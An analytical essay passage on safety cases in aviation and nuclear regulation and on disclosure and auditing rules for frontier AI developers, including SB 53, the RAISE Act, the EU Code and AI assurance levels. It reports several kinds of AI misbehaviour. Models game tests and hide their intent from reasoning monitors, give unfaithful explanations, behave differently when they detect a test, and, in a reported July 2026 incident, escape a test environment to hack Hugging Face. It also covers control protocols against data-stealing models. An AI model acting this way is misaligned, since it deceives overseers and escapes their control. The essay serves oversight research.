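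He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind the people writing them that their task was to manage risks and not to assume safety. He wanted the regulator or the armed services to write and maintain the cases instead of paying industry to do it, with a major role for front-line maintainers and operators. Each aircraft should have one concise case, kept up to date throughout its life. The cases should be easy to understand, proportionate to the risks and supported by few documents. His proposed definition required only "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable.

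Many of his criticisms had been made before. At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, also led by Lord Cullen, a senior railway inspector had called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

People are more likely to read a short safety case, and Nimrod shows how much that matters, but a shorter case also leaves more unsaid. This does little harm while its readers work on the aircraft and can ask each other, but a regulator who opens it 15 years later may not know what its writers took for granted. Bringing the work in-house also has a drawback, because the manufacturer usually knows the design best. Haddon-Cave's proposals make most sense if the in-house writers can still question the manufacturer's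 engineers and anyone can still check the detailed evidence.

The government accepted the need for a new regulator, and UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) lists the creation of a military aviation authority among the government's responses. The new name for safety cases did not last, since a later military manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the old one. The review also influenced civilian regulators. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) includes an appendix in its guidance for inspectors on the shortcomings that the review found in military safety cases generally.

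### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem lies in the method as well as in how people use it. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is and may overlook evidence that it is not, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion named after a newspaper article, Leveson (2014) argued that engineers who have to follow a set process do not choose what to show the regulator and cannot ignore negative evidence in the same way.

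She also doubted that the United States could find enough regulators able to judge such arguments, or would pay for them. In her experience, some of the American companies promoting safety cases hoped to escape the rigorous procedures they already had to follow.

In *Fwd* (2014), a later message in the discussion, Leveson described an air traffic control standard that set goals without specifying how to meet them. Many experts on both sides of the Atlantic had approved it, but her team easily found important cases missing from the supporting analysis. The analysis also contained probabilities "pulled from thin air, particularly about human behavior". Until engineers have better ways to show that a design meets a goal, she would rather require specific tasks, including hazard analysis (the search for ways a system could cause harm).

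Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway, replied that developers select facts for regulators under any system. A perfect record of a test or review may reveal nothing about how well it was done. The 737 MAX case supports his point, because the FAA required specific safety assessments and Boeing still left important details about MCAS out of what it filed. A regulator can require an engineer to carry out a hazard analysis but cannot ensure that she thinks hard about the answer.

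Still, confirmation bias is a serious problem. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that a safety case free of it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some common criticisms, such as the idea that engineers write the cases only at the end of a project, but consider the criticism about confirmation bias credible.

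Wilkinson answers that a capable regulator should challenge every safety case, and that British and Australian offshore regulators strongly emphasize doing so. He and Leveson both think that the method depends on a regulator with the skill to find the weak points, but they disagree about whether governments will provide one. Nobody challenged the Nimrod safety case in this way. QinetiQ was meant to be independent, but it never read the reports.

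### Building the doubts into the argument

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), which considers how safety cases might apply to AI, the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend a stricter version of the method that they call Assurance 2.0. Both were early advocates of structured safety cases. Assurance 2.0 deals explicitly with bias and with how much confidence a claim deserves, and they want the finished case to be something others can challenge.

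Engineers preparing such a case look for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. They record each one beside the claim it challenges and either answer it or admit that some doubt remains. The argument is complete only when they can find no credible new information that would overturn it.

For the Nimrod, one claim might have been that fuel would not reach the hot duct. An obvious defeater is that the aircraft's couplings had leaked before. To answer it, the authors would have needed the leak records and probably a conversation with the mechanics at Kinloss. Asking for defeaters improves on asking only for supporting evidence, because the authors have to look for evidence against their own claims.

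But a safety case can record only the defeaters its authors think of. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute modern aircraft accidents involving such systems to failures in deciding what the systems must guard against, citing MCAS as an example, and none to failures in checking that engineers had built them as specified. Finding hazards still requires human skill and experience, so authors who know nothing about airline crews or ageing couplings will miss the same hazards whatever notation they use.

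The Nimrod safety case recorded a doubt about the duct by marking H73 "Open", but the people who signed off the case either did not read that far or did not think it mattered. Assurance 2.0 would have made the doubt harder to overlook, but someone would still have had to be willing to delay the sign-off.

### Do safety cases improve safety?

There is little evidence for or against the value of safety cases. Habli and colleagues conclude that the evidence for it "is poor". The main study of safety cases' effectiveness relied on earlier literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Accounts of successful large projects are hard to compare because the systems differ so much, and no company will pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Most other safety methods have the same problem.

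Leveson has written that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson points out that she gave no source and that the published North Sea data do not support the claim. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore rules took effect, so they cannot show whether safety improved at that point. Leveson's best counterexample is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record without safety cases. As Wilkinson says, the navy runs a few similar classes of submarine, so fixed rules suit it better than they would suit dozens of companies with different platforms.

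The most useful evidence on offshore safety cases comes from a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that the rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing a safety case. Views were mixed on whether safety culture had improved, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. These findings don't show whether accidents became less frequent, but they are relevant here because the Nimrod needed better hazard identification.

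Sujan (2016) reviewed safety cases in six British industries and suggested that hospitals might do better to use them to set out their risks than to prove to a regulator that the hospital is acceptably safe. This would reduce the pressure to reach a reassuring conclusion, though a regulator would still have to decide when a risk was too high.

Habli and colleagues want researchers to watch engineers preparing safety cases, partly to find out how much the work helps the engineers understand their own systems. If that understanding is the main benefit, an organisation that pays outsiders to write its safety case loses much of it, even when the document is good.

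## What AI developers must disclose, and what the documents can show

Companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, now have to write about safety too. In September 2025 California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first law of its kind in the United States. Like Britain's offshore safety rules, it lets each developer decide how to manage its risks. The largest developers must publish their approach and follow it. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the European Union has a Code of Practice that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed.

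ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, includes the legislature's reasons for the law. Lawmakers wanted the government and the public to have timely and accurate information, and they expected prompt incident reports to help officials respond to new dangers.

### Who has to write what

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), each of these large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with making weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks by AI systems acting on their own, and models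 that escape their developer's control. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed frontier model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state whether outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that developers already publish with most new models, can serve as this report.

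Other documents go only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office. The law's text, as published by the law firm Sidley, exempts both kinds of document from public records requests.

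| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Main documents | Public framework and a public report on each new model | Public framework and a public report on each new model | Framework and model reports, sent to the regulator |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
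| Time allowed for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Lawyers have described the RAISE Act in conflicting ways, probably because New York amended it. In January 2026 Kodama and Chen wrote that it required more detailed frameworks than SB 53. The governor signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two laws now require the same frameworks and transparency reports. But New York's new office can make rules, so the requirements may diverge again.

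The EU Code gives the regulator more information than the public. Developers that sign it send the European AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model, generally without redactions, but may limit what they publish to summaries. After a serious incident, they must explain its root cause and the chain of events that led to it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

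### What developers may leave out

SB 53 lets developers redact their public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted versions for at least five years, as the legal news site LexBlog explains. Redactions can protect the public, because a detailed account of how testers checked whether a model could help make a nerve agent might itself help somebody make one.

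Trade secret redactions are harder to limit. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, points out that almost any information can qualify as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy makes it commercially valuable. Suppose a developer invents an efficient safety test that competitors could copy once they knew the basic idea. The developer could redact the entire procedure and still comply with the law, so the public would learn only that the model had passed a test.

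The state bills Hattingh reviewed, as they stood in September 2025, required developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as they could without revealing what they had redacted, but included no procedure for contesting the redactions. The New York, Illinois and Michigan bills would at least have let the attorney general request an unredacted copy, but the California bill had no such provision. Hattingh proposed overriding trade secrecy when the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk, and allowing the state to challenge redactions.

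Limits on redaction may be harder to add later. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, the US Supreme Court ruled that the government could not freely publish pesticide data that it had promised to keep secret, because the company had reasonably relied on the promise. AI developers used to redacting whatever they consider a trade secret could make a similar argument against a stricter law.

A summary can hide more than a redaction because readers can't see where something was left out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, as allowing published results to be "redacted or summarized where necessary". SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments. Boeing gave the FAA a summary of its hazard analysis for the 737 MAX, and the assumptions that mattered stayed in the company's internal documents.

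### The first year of SB 53

The main review of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. It describes the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policies. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and then tries to verify what they disclose. This approach came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

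Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and note that New York and Illinois have followed it. They are less satisfied with California's ability to verify anything, and write that the state still has to strengthen the testing and assessment of models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also consider some basic questions unsettled, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

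The problem with incident reports became obvious in July 2026. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), none of these incidents triggered SB 53, and the public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

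The state told reporters that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the incidents that the law requires developers to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around its controls, but the state evidently did not think the attack fitted that description either.

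OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. The proposal closely describes what had just happened at Hugging Face, much as the aviation law Congress passed in 2020 describes MCAS.

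California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced in September that the state was also investigating OpenAI and that the attorney general had ordered the company to provide information. The state sued in November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims. A court has yet to decide whether these allegations are true.

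Three days after the state sued, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go well beyond disclosure. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing and have the power to order a dangerous model shut down. Newsom criticised the federal government for leaving regulation to the companies, although SB 53 had also left them to write their own frameworks.

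OpenAI knew what had happened in the Hugging Face attack and could describe it, but no rule required it to. The attack is therefore a poor example of tacit knowledge preventing disclosure. Lawmakers can fix a reporting threshold fairly easily, but it is much harder to write a rule that captures how people at a developer decide whether a model is dangerous.

### The judgement behind a test result

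Suppose testers want to know whether a model could break into a well-defended computer network. They build a practice network, give the model instructions and tools, and let it try. If the model fails, it may be incapable of the task, or the testers may have worded the instructions badly, chosen the wrong tools or given up too soon. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out what a model can do.

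A report that a model "could not complete the task" means little without the number of attempts, which a developer can easily publish. If a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.98^10, or about 82%. For a hundred attempts, the chance is only about 13%.

The quality of the attempts is harder to report. An experienced tester might read a few failed attempts, see that the model had nearly succeeded or had used the wrong format, and change the set-up. She may have no rule for when to stop. As with the sapphire measurements in Glasgow and Moscow, two AI laboratories could report the same failed test after very different efforts.

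The EU Code is meant to guarantee good conditions for this work. According to Kodama and Chen, its requirements include enough computing power and staff and, where appropriate, access to a model's written reasoning and to a version with few safeguards. The Code also recommends at least 20 business days for testing before a model's release. These conditions remove common excuses for a weak test but cannot make the testers skilful, so the Code also calls for adequately qualified evaluators. Someone then has to judge who is qualified, which brings the regulator back to Downer's second-order question of whom to trust.

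Testers also have to consider whether the model detected that it was being tested, since a model that did may behave better than in real use. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can search this text for remarks about being tested. But a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, or mention them without changing what it does. People who have read thousands of transcripts probably get better at spotting scenarios that look staged, though they may struggle to explain how they can tell.

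This distinction has legal consequences in California. When a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can be a reportable incident, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to bring it out. Someone at the company has to decide which of these happened before the company reports anything to the state.

Staff training an AI model watch many measurements, some of which jump or fall for harmless reasons, and they cannot investigate every change. The inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had the same difficulty with the plant's problem reports. An AI developer's published documents will normally cover only the odd results that somebody thought worth pursuing.

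### A penalty in the wrong place

A training result can look like progress when it is not. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks, where it sometimes took shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without doing the work. They then penalised the model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model kept cheating but hid its intention.

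Training makes penalised behaviour less likely. A model that is penalised when its reasoning mentions a shortcut can avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Suppose a developer means to penalise the shortcuts themselves but, in one training run, accidentally penalises the written reasoning instead. Before that run, the model took shortcuts in 40 of every 100 tasks and mentioned 30 of them. Afterwards, it still takes 40 but mentions only 10. The unmentioned shortcuts have tripled, from 10 to 30, but anyone who counted only the mentioned ones would see a fall of two-thirds and might think the training was working.

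The penalty has made the reasoning look more honest while making it less useful to the people who monitor the model.

Suppose the developer then describes the mistake in its system card, along with more familiar claims about the finished model. People outside the company could test some of these claims more fully than others.

| The developer's claim | What an outsider can check | What requires access to the developer's records or staff |
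|---|---|---|
| Engineers applied the penalty to the reasoning by accident | Whether the explanation makes technical sense, and whether a similar mistake has a similar effect on another model | The training code, and when staff noticed the mistake |
| Openly discussed shortcuts fell by two-thirds | Whether the figure is consistent with any other results the developer publishes | The transcripts, and how the developer decided what counted as a shortcut |
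| Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 10 to 30 in every 100 tasks | That this is a threefold increase | How the developer found shortcuts that the model had not mentioned, and how many it missed |
| The developer does not penalise what models write in their reasoning | Whether the developer keeps making the same commitment | The scoring code for each training run |
| The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it | How the model behaves in tests that outsiders build themselves | How hard the developer's testers tried, and whether the model recognised the tests |
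| The model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training | Almost nothing, because training happens inside the company | How many episodes staff examined, and what they counted as gaming |

The claim that the developer does not penalise written reasoning shows why the right-hand column matters. The developer meant to follow this policy during the run that went wrong, so a regulator who asked about it that week would have received an honest answer that was false for at least one model. Only somebody who compared the policy with the training code, or looked closely at how the model behaved, could have discovered the difference.

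The claims about sabotage and gaming depend more on judgement. A report of no sabotage is reassuring if the testers created situations in which a badly behaved model would probably have committed sabotage, and if the model responded as though those situations were real. An outside researcher with access to the model could learn more by running new tests than by rereading the system card, but she still could not examine what the model did earlier in training.

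A developer has little to gain from revealing an embarrassing mistake, so its account of one is more credible than a claim of success. But the developer chooses which mistakes to describe, and outsiders cannot tell from the system card how many other strange results the developer's staff noticed or dismissed.

### Tacit, secret or unknown

A regulator would need different remedies to fill different gaps in such a system card. The developer could immediately hand over its training code and its definition of a shortcut. If it refused, the obstacle would be secrecy, which a law or subpoena could overcome.

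No law could make a developer disclose an experienced tester's sense that a transcript looks wrong. Much of this knowledge is probably relational in Collins's terms, since testers could explain a good deal of it if asked about particular examples. An outsider might learn more by sitting with testers while they sort 50 transcripts than by reading their written procedure. The testers' shared sense of how strange a result must be before they halt a training run is closer to the mechanics' understanding of "excessive wear".

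Other gaps come from ignorance. Researchers do not fully understand how closely a model's written reasoning matches the process that produces its answers, but experiments show that the two can differ. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions arranged so that the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) for a new question, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Finding out how often this happens in other models would require further research. A subpoena or a long apprenticeship at a developer would not settle it, because even the people with the most experience do not know.

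Developers can blur these categories, sometimes without meaning to. A developer might justify a decision in a system card by citing its staff's "expert judgement", which could mean a skill the staff cannot explain, a reason the company would rather not publish, or a guess. A rough test is to have several of the company's testers independently judge the same unlabelled transcripts. If they largely agree but cannot say why, they may share a real skill, or perhaps a bias. If they can give their reasons but the company's lawyers object to publishing them, the problem is secrecy. If they disagree widely, they may lack the expertise the card claims.

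Some information belongs in more than one category. Hattingh lists "knowledge of what does not work" as a possible trade secret. An AI developer could therefore treat its record of failed attempts as valuable property, although Collins wanted scientists to report such failures.

### What disclosure does well

The published documents are still useful. Before SB 53, a California developer could publish a safety policy and abandon it without breaking any AI safety law. Now it can face a penalty for doing so, and the law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer has to publish any change to its framework within 30 days. Outsiders can check some of this without technical access by comparing old and new versions. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, was possible only because the frameworks were public.

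The penalty is small for such companies. The strictest rules cover only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of their revenue. Under the law, lawyers may also be tempted to make a framework vaguer, because a promise to take "appropriate" measures is hard to break. But journalists, customers and employees can compare frameworks, and a vague one looks bad beside a competitor's specific one.

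*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a paper on models that companies use before or without releasing them, accepts that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider can check its reports. But it argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that officials can use if the claims turn out to be wrong. This seems too optimistic about incentives, given that FirstEnergy misled the NRC in writing. The paper is right about the value of the record, though, since prosecutors used FirstEnergy's letters to prove what the company had told the regulator.

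Detailed reports can also pass on know-how. Any developer that reads the paper by Baker and colleagues can check whether its own scoring code penalises written reasoning, and can count unmentioned shortcuts as well as admitted ones. Published scale drawings and part numbers helped the builders of TEA lasers in the same way. Readers who still need to phone the people who did the work will know what to ask.

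SB 53 also protects some of the people who hold this knowledge. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing risk if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the attorney general. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates. These protections would help an engineer with clear evidence more than one with Boisjoly's kind of worry, because an employee needs reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger before reporting it to the state.

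*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A 2025 rule prescribing particular tests would probably already be out of date. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus around requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The aviation and nuclear cases suggest that mandatory transparency is a reasonable place to start, provided the regulator does not mistake a complete set of documents for an assessment of the model.

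### Code, logs and transcripts

AI developers do nearly all their work on computers, so they can store the code for a training run, the settings, the measurements taken along the way and every word a model wrote during a test. A technician's extra quarter turn of a handwheel leaves no trace. A laser builder had to visit another laboratory to see how long a wire was, but the equivalent detail in an AI system is probably a number in a file. An AI developer might therefore object that lasers and valves are misleading comparisons.

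The objection is largely right about one kind of knowledge. AI development involves little bodily skill, so a regulator with the complete files would not need physical details such as whose skin had greased the thread. The files could also expose facts the engineers had missed, such as a penalty applied to the wrong text, which would be visible in the code. Software, including other AI models, can search far more of this material than people could read.

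Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, an AI developer can also copy a model exactly and let a second team repeat a test on it, or restart training from a saved stage with one setting changed. Such experiments could help settle some disputes about judgement. For example, if a regulator suspects that testers gave up too early, another team can try for longer.

But records mostly preserve what people did, and a regulator often needs to know why they did it. A log might show when an engineer stopped a training run, but not what bothered her or which other warnings she ignored. She may have discussed the decision with a colleague over lunch, where nobody wrote it down. The settings file will contain thousands of numbers, most of which do not matter, and a newcomer will not know which ones do. Readers of Braginsky's book faced the same problem of mismatched salience.

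Records at Davis-Besse were plentiful, but nobody recognised from them that the reactor was damaged. An automated search has a similar limit, because somebody must specify what to look for or judge the results.

Like a ship's log, an AI transcript can be wrong. It also has a weakness of its own, because the model writes part of it and training can change what the model writes, including what it leaves out. After the training Baker and colleagues tried, a search for shortcuts in the model's reasoning would have missed a larger share of them than before.

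Outsiders seldom have these records. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services summaries and incident reports, but not routine access to code or transcripts. The argument from digital records is therefore a good reason to let regulators examine more of a developer's material, but a much weaker reason to rely on the documents that developers publish now.

### Safety cases for AI models

Some researchers have tried to connect all this evidence in a safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) sketches an argument that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The writer of the safety case first identifies ways someone could use the model to cause harm, then chooses test tasks that stand in for the important steps. If the model fails these tasks in suitable tests, the writer argues that it could not carry out those steps in a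 real attack.

A critic can challenge each step. The test tasks may be easier or harder than a real attack, or the writer may have overlooked a way of using the model. The case also depends on a claim that the testers tried hard enough, so the problem of elicitation remains, but the developer must at least state that claim openly and offer evidence for it.

An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability stops working once the model gains that ability. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) instead bases its argument on the safeguards around a model that might be able to steal confidential data from the company using it. A team of testers builds versions of the model that try to steal data, and the company measures how often its safeguards stop them. The company then has to argue that the testers' attacks were strong enough, that the safeguards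 will work as well in real use, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

Both papers offer sketches, and neither shows that a safety case has made a real model safer. But they suggest that developers could usefully disclose how test scores justify a release. A safety case has to explain this, whereas a system card that lists test scores leaves readers to guess. A developer writing a safety case may still favour evidence that the model is safe, as Leveson would expect, and the method does not guarantee that a sceptical reader will see the case before the release.

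AI safety cases also lack the long service records behind the FAA's accurate predictions about airliners. Developers often replace a frontier model within months, and each new one may have abilities that the last did not. They cannot assume that a model's record applies even to a slightly modified version, because a small change in training, such as a penalty on written reasoning, can alter behaviour considerably.

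Popular models gather a large amount of use in a short time, which provides some evidence about how often they fail. If a million independent conversations pass without a certain failure, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below three in a million. But this estimate applies only to the same model used in the same way. A million conversations about recipes and spreadsheets provide almost no evidence about how the model would behave with access to a company's servers, and a later model would need a new count.

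## Auditors and inspectors inside AI companies

A regulator that wants to see more than an AI developer publishes can send inspectors into the company to read the training code, look through test transcripts and ask staff about decisions that nobody wrote down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the 1970s, but AI developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators and agree the terms in private.

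*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic approach, in which an auditor would examine a developer's confidential material and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors do with company accounts. The paper argues that publication alone cannot show whether a developer deserves trust, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Several of its contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models and might expect to carry out these audits, so they have a stake in the proposal but also know current practice well.

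### Four levels of assurance

The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit know how much confidence to place in it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Staff interviews | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Key staff, about how the company is organised | No glaring problems, but the auditor relies heavily on the company's word |
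| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months or more | Some of the internal workings of key systems, samples of training and testing logs, safety cases and records of decisions | Staff in safety, security, policy and product teams | Based mainly on direct evidence, if the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety, with authority to examine anything | Everyone relevant | Very likely to be right, though elaborate deception remains possible |
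| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers, and inspections of its sites at short notice | Staff at short notice, by several independent teams | Reliable even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat |

An AAL-1 auditor can send a model any questions she likes and switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. After three weeks, she might report that she found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But most of what she knows about how the company trained the model comes only from its staff's written statements. Brundage and colleagues accept that she would miss deliberate concealment and any ability that requires sophisticated elicitation.

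At AAL-2 the auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests. This may be the best opportunity to find tacit knowledge. An auditor who follows the written procedure and gets a different score, like a physicist whose copied laser will not fire, knows that the written account is incomplete and can ask the company's testers what they did. They may have made a choice that seemed too obvious to record, or the company may have reported only its most flattering results.

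AAL-2 auditors see only samples of the logs. Suppose a developer has done 1,000 training runs and accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning in five of them. An auditor who checks 50 runs at random has about a 77% chance of missing all five. To cut that chance to 5%, she would have to check about 450. She might find an affected run sooner by asking the engineers which runs had puzzled them.

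AAL-3 is the closest to resident inspection. Auditors review training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen, so they can hear which worries people raise and then drop before anyone writes the minutes. AAL-4 adds defences against a company actively trying to deceive auditors, including unannounced inspections. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control, and think governments might need it to verify a US-China agreement on AI.

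In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year, if companies invested in protecting their secrets and agreed on methods. AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year. The cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. Even $5 million would be only 1% of annual revenue for the smallest company under SB 53's strictest rules, so a shortage of qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

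An auditor can be right about the system she examined and still give a misleading picture of the company, which may be running other models with fewer safeguards. For example, an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was still testing them internally. A company can also change a system after the audit by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

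### What auditors could learn from staff

Companies can also audit themselves. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examine how an AI developer could set up a team that reports directly to its board, as banks and listed companies commonly do. They sort the information that auditors might use into four classes:

- structural information, such as safety policies and organisation charts
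- procedural information, such as internal reports and descriptions of how safeguards should work
- operational information, such as staff interviews, incident records and the results of internal tests
- technical information, such as code, logs and model evaluations.

Structural information is the least likely to reveal tacit knowledge. An organisation chart shows who has the authority to stop a release, but not whose objections people take seriously. Procedural information is more detailed, but it mostly records what the company expects its staff to do, so an auditor needs another source to find out what they actually do.

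Interviews can bring out relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but have not thought to mention. They probably work best when the auditor asks about a particular case. Testers may simply repeat the written policy if she asks how they decide when to stop, but they have to describe a real decision if she asks why they stopped one test after 40 attempts. She can ask that second question only if she has seen the log, so operational and technical information are more useful together than separately.

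Interviews are less useful for knowledge that staff cannot put into words, such as how experienced testers recognise a suspicious transcript. An auditor who sat with the testers could judge some transcripts herself and compare her answers with theirs to get some idea of how much she was missing.

Internal auditors have more time to learn in this way, and a company has less reason to fear that they will leak its secrets. But they depend on the company for their careers, as Boeing's representatives did. Gomez and colleagues suggest having a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This would combine inside knowledge with some independence, though the public would still have to trust the board to act on what the auditors reported.

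### What METR has been able to see

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, has done some of this work at the developers' invitation. Other outside groups include Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Irregular, which tests their skill at cyberattacks. Most of these evaluations cover a particular model. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outsiders were checking how the companies were run or whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

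For METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed the report before METR published it. In the reasoning, METR found passages about whether the model was being tested. METR could not have learned this from the scores alone, and it affects how far the scores can be relied on.

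METR had to take OpenAI's answers about training largely on trust, so the evaluation was roughly at AAL-1. OpenAI's right to review the report is also a weakness, because readers cannot tell what a reviewer has asked an evaluator to remove. This is true even if OpenAI used the right only to protect confidential information. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work.

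METR has since done more than test models before their release. It also investigated the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026).

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

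The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 sketch of an AI control safety case, the company said the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. Korbak responded that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

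These statements do not establish which account is right, and both could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator might still share something the company is entitled to protect. A company might also enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against staff who criticise it.

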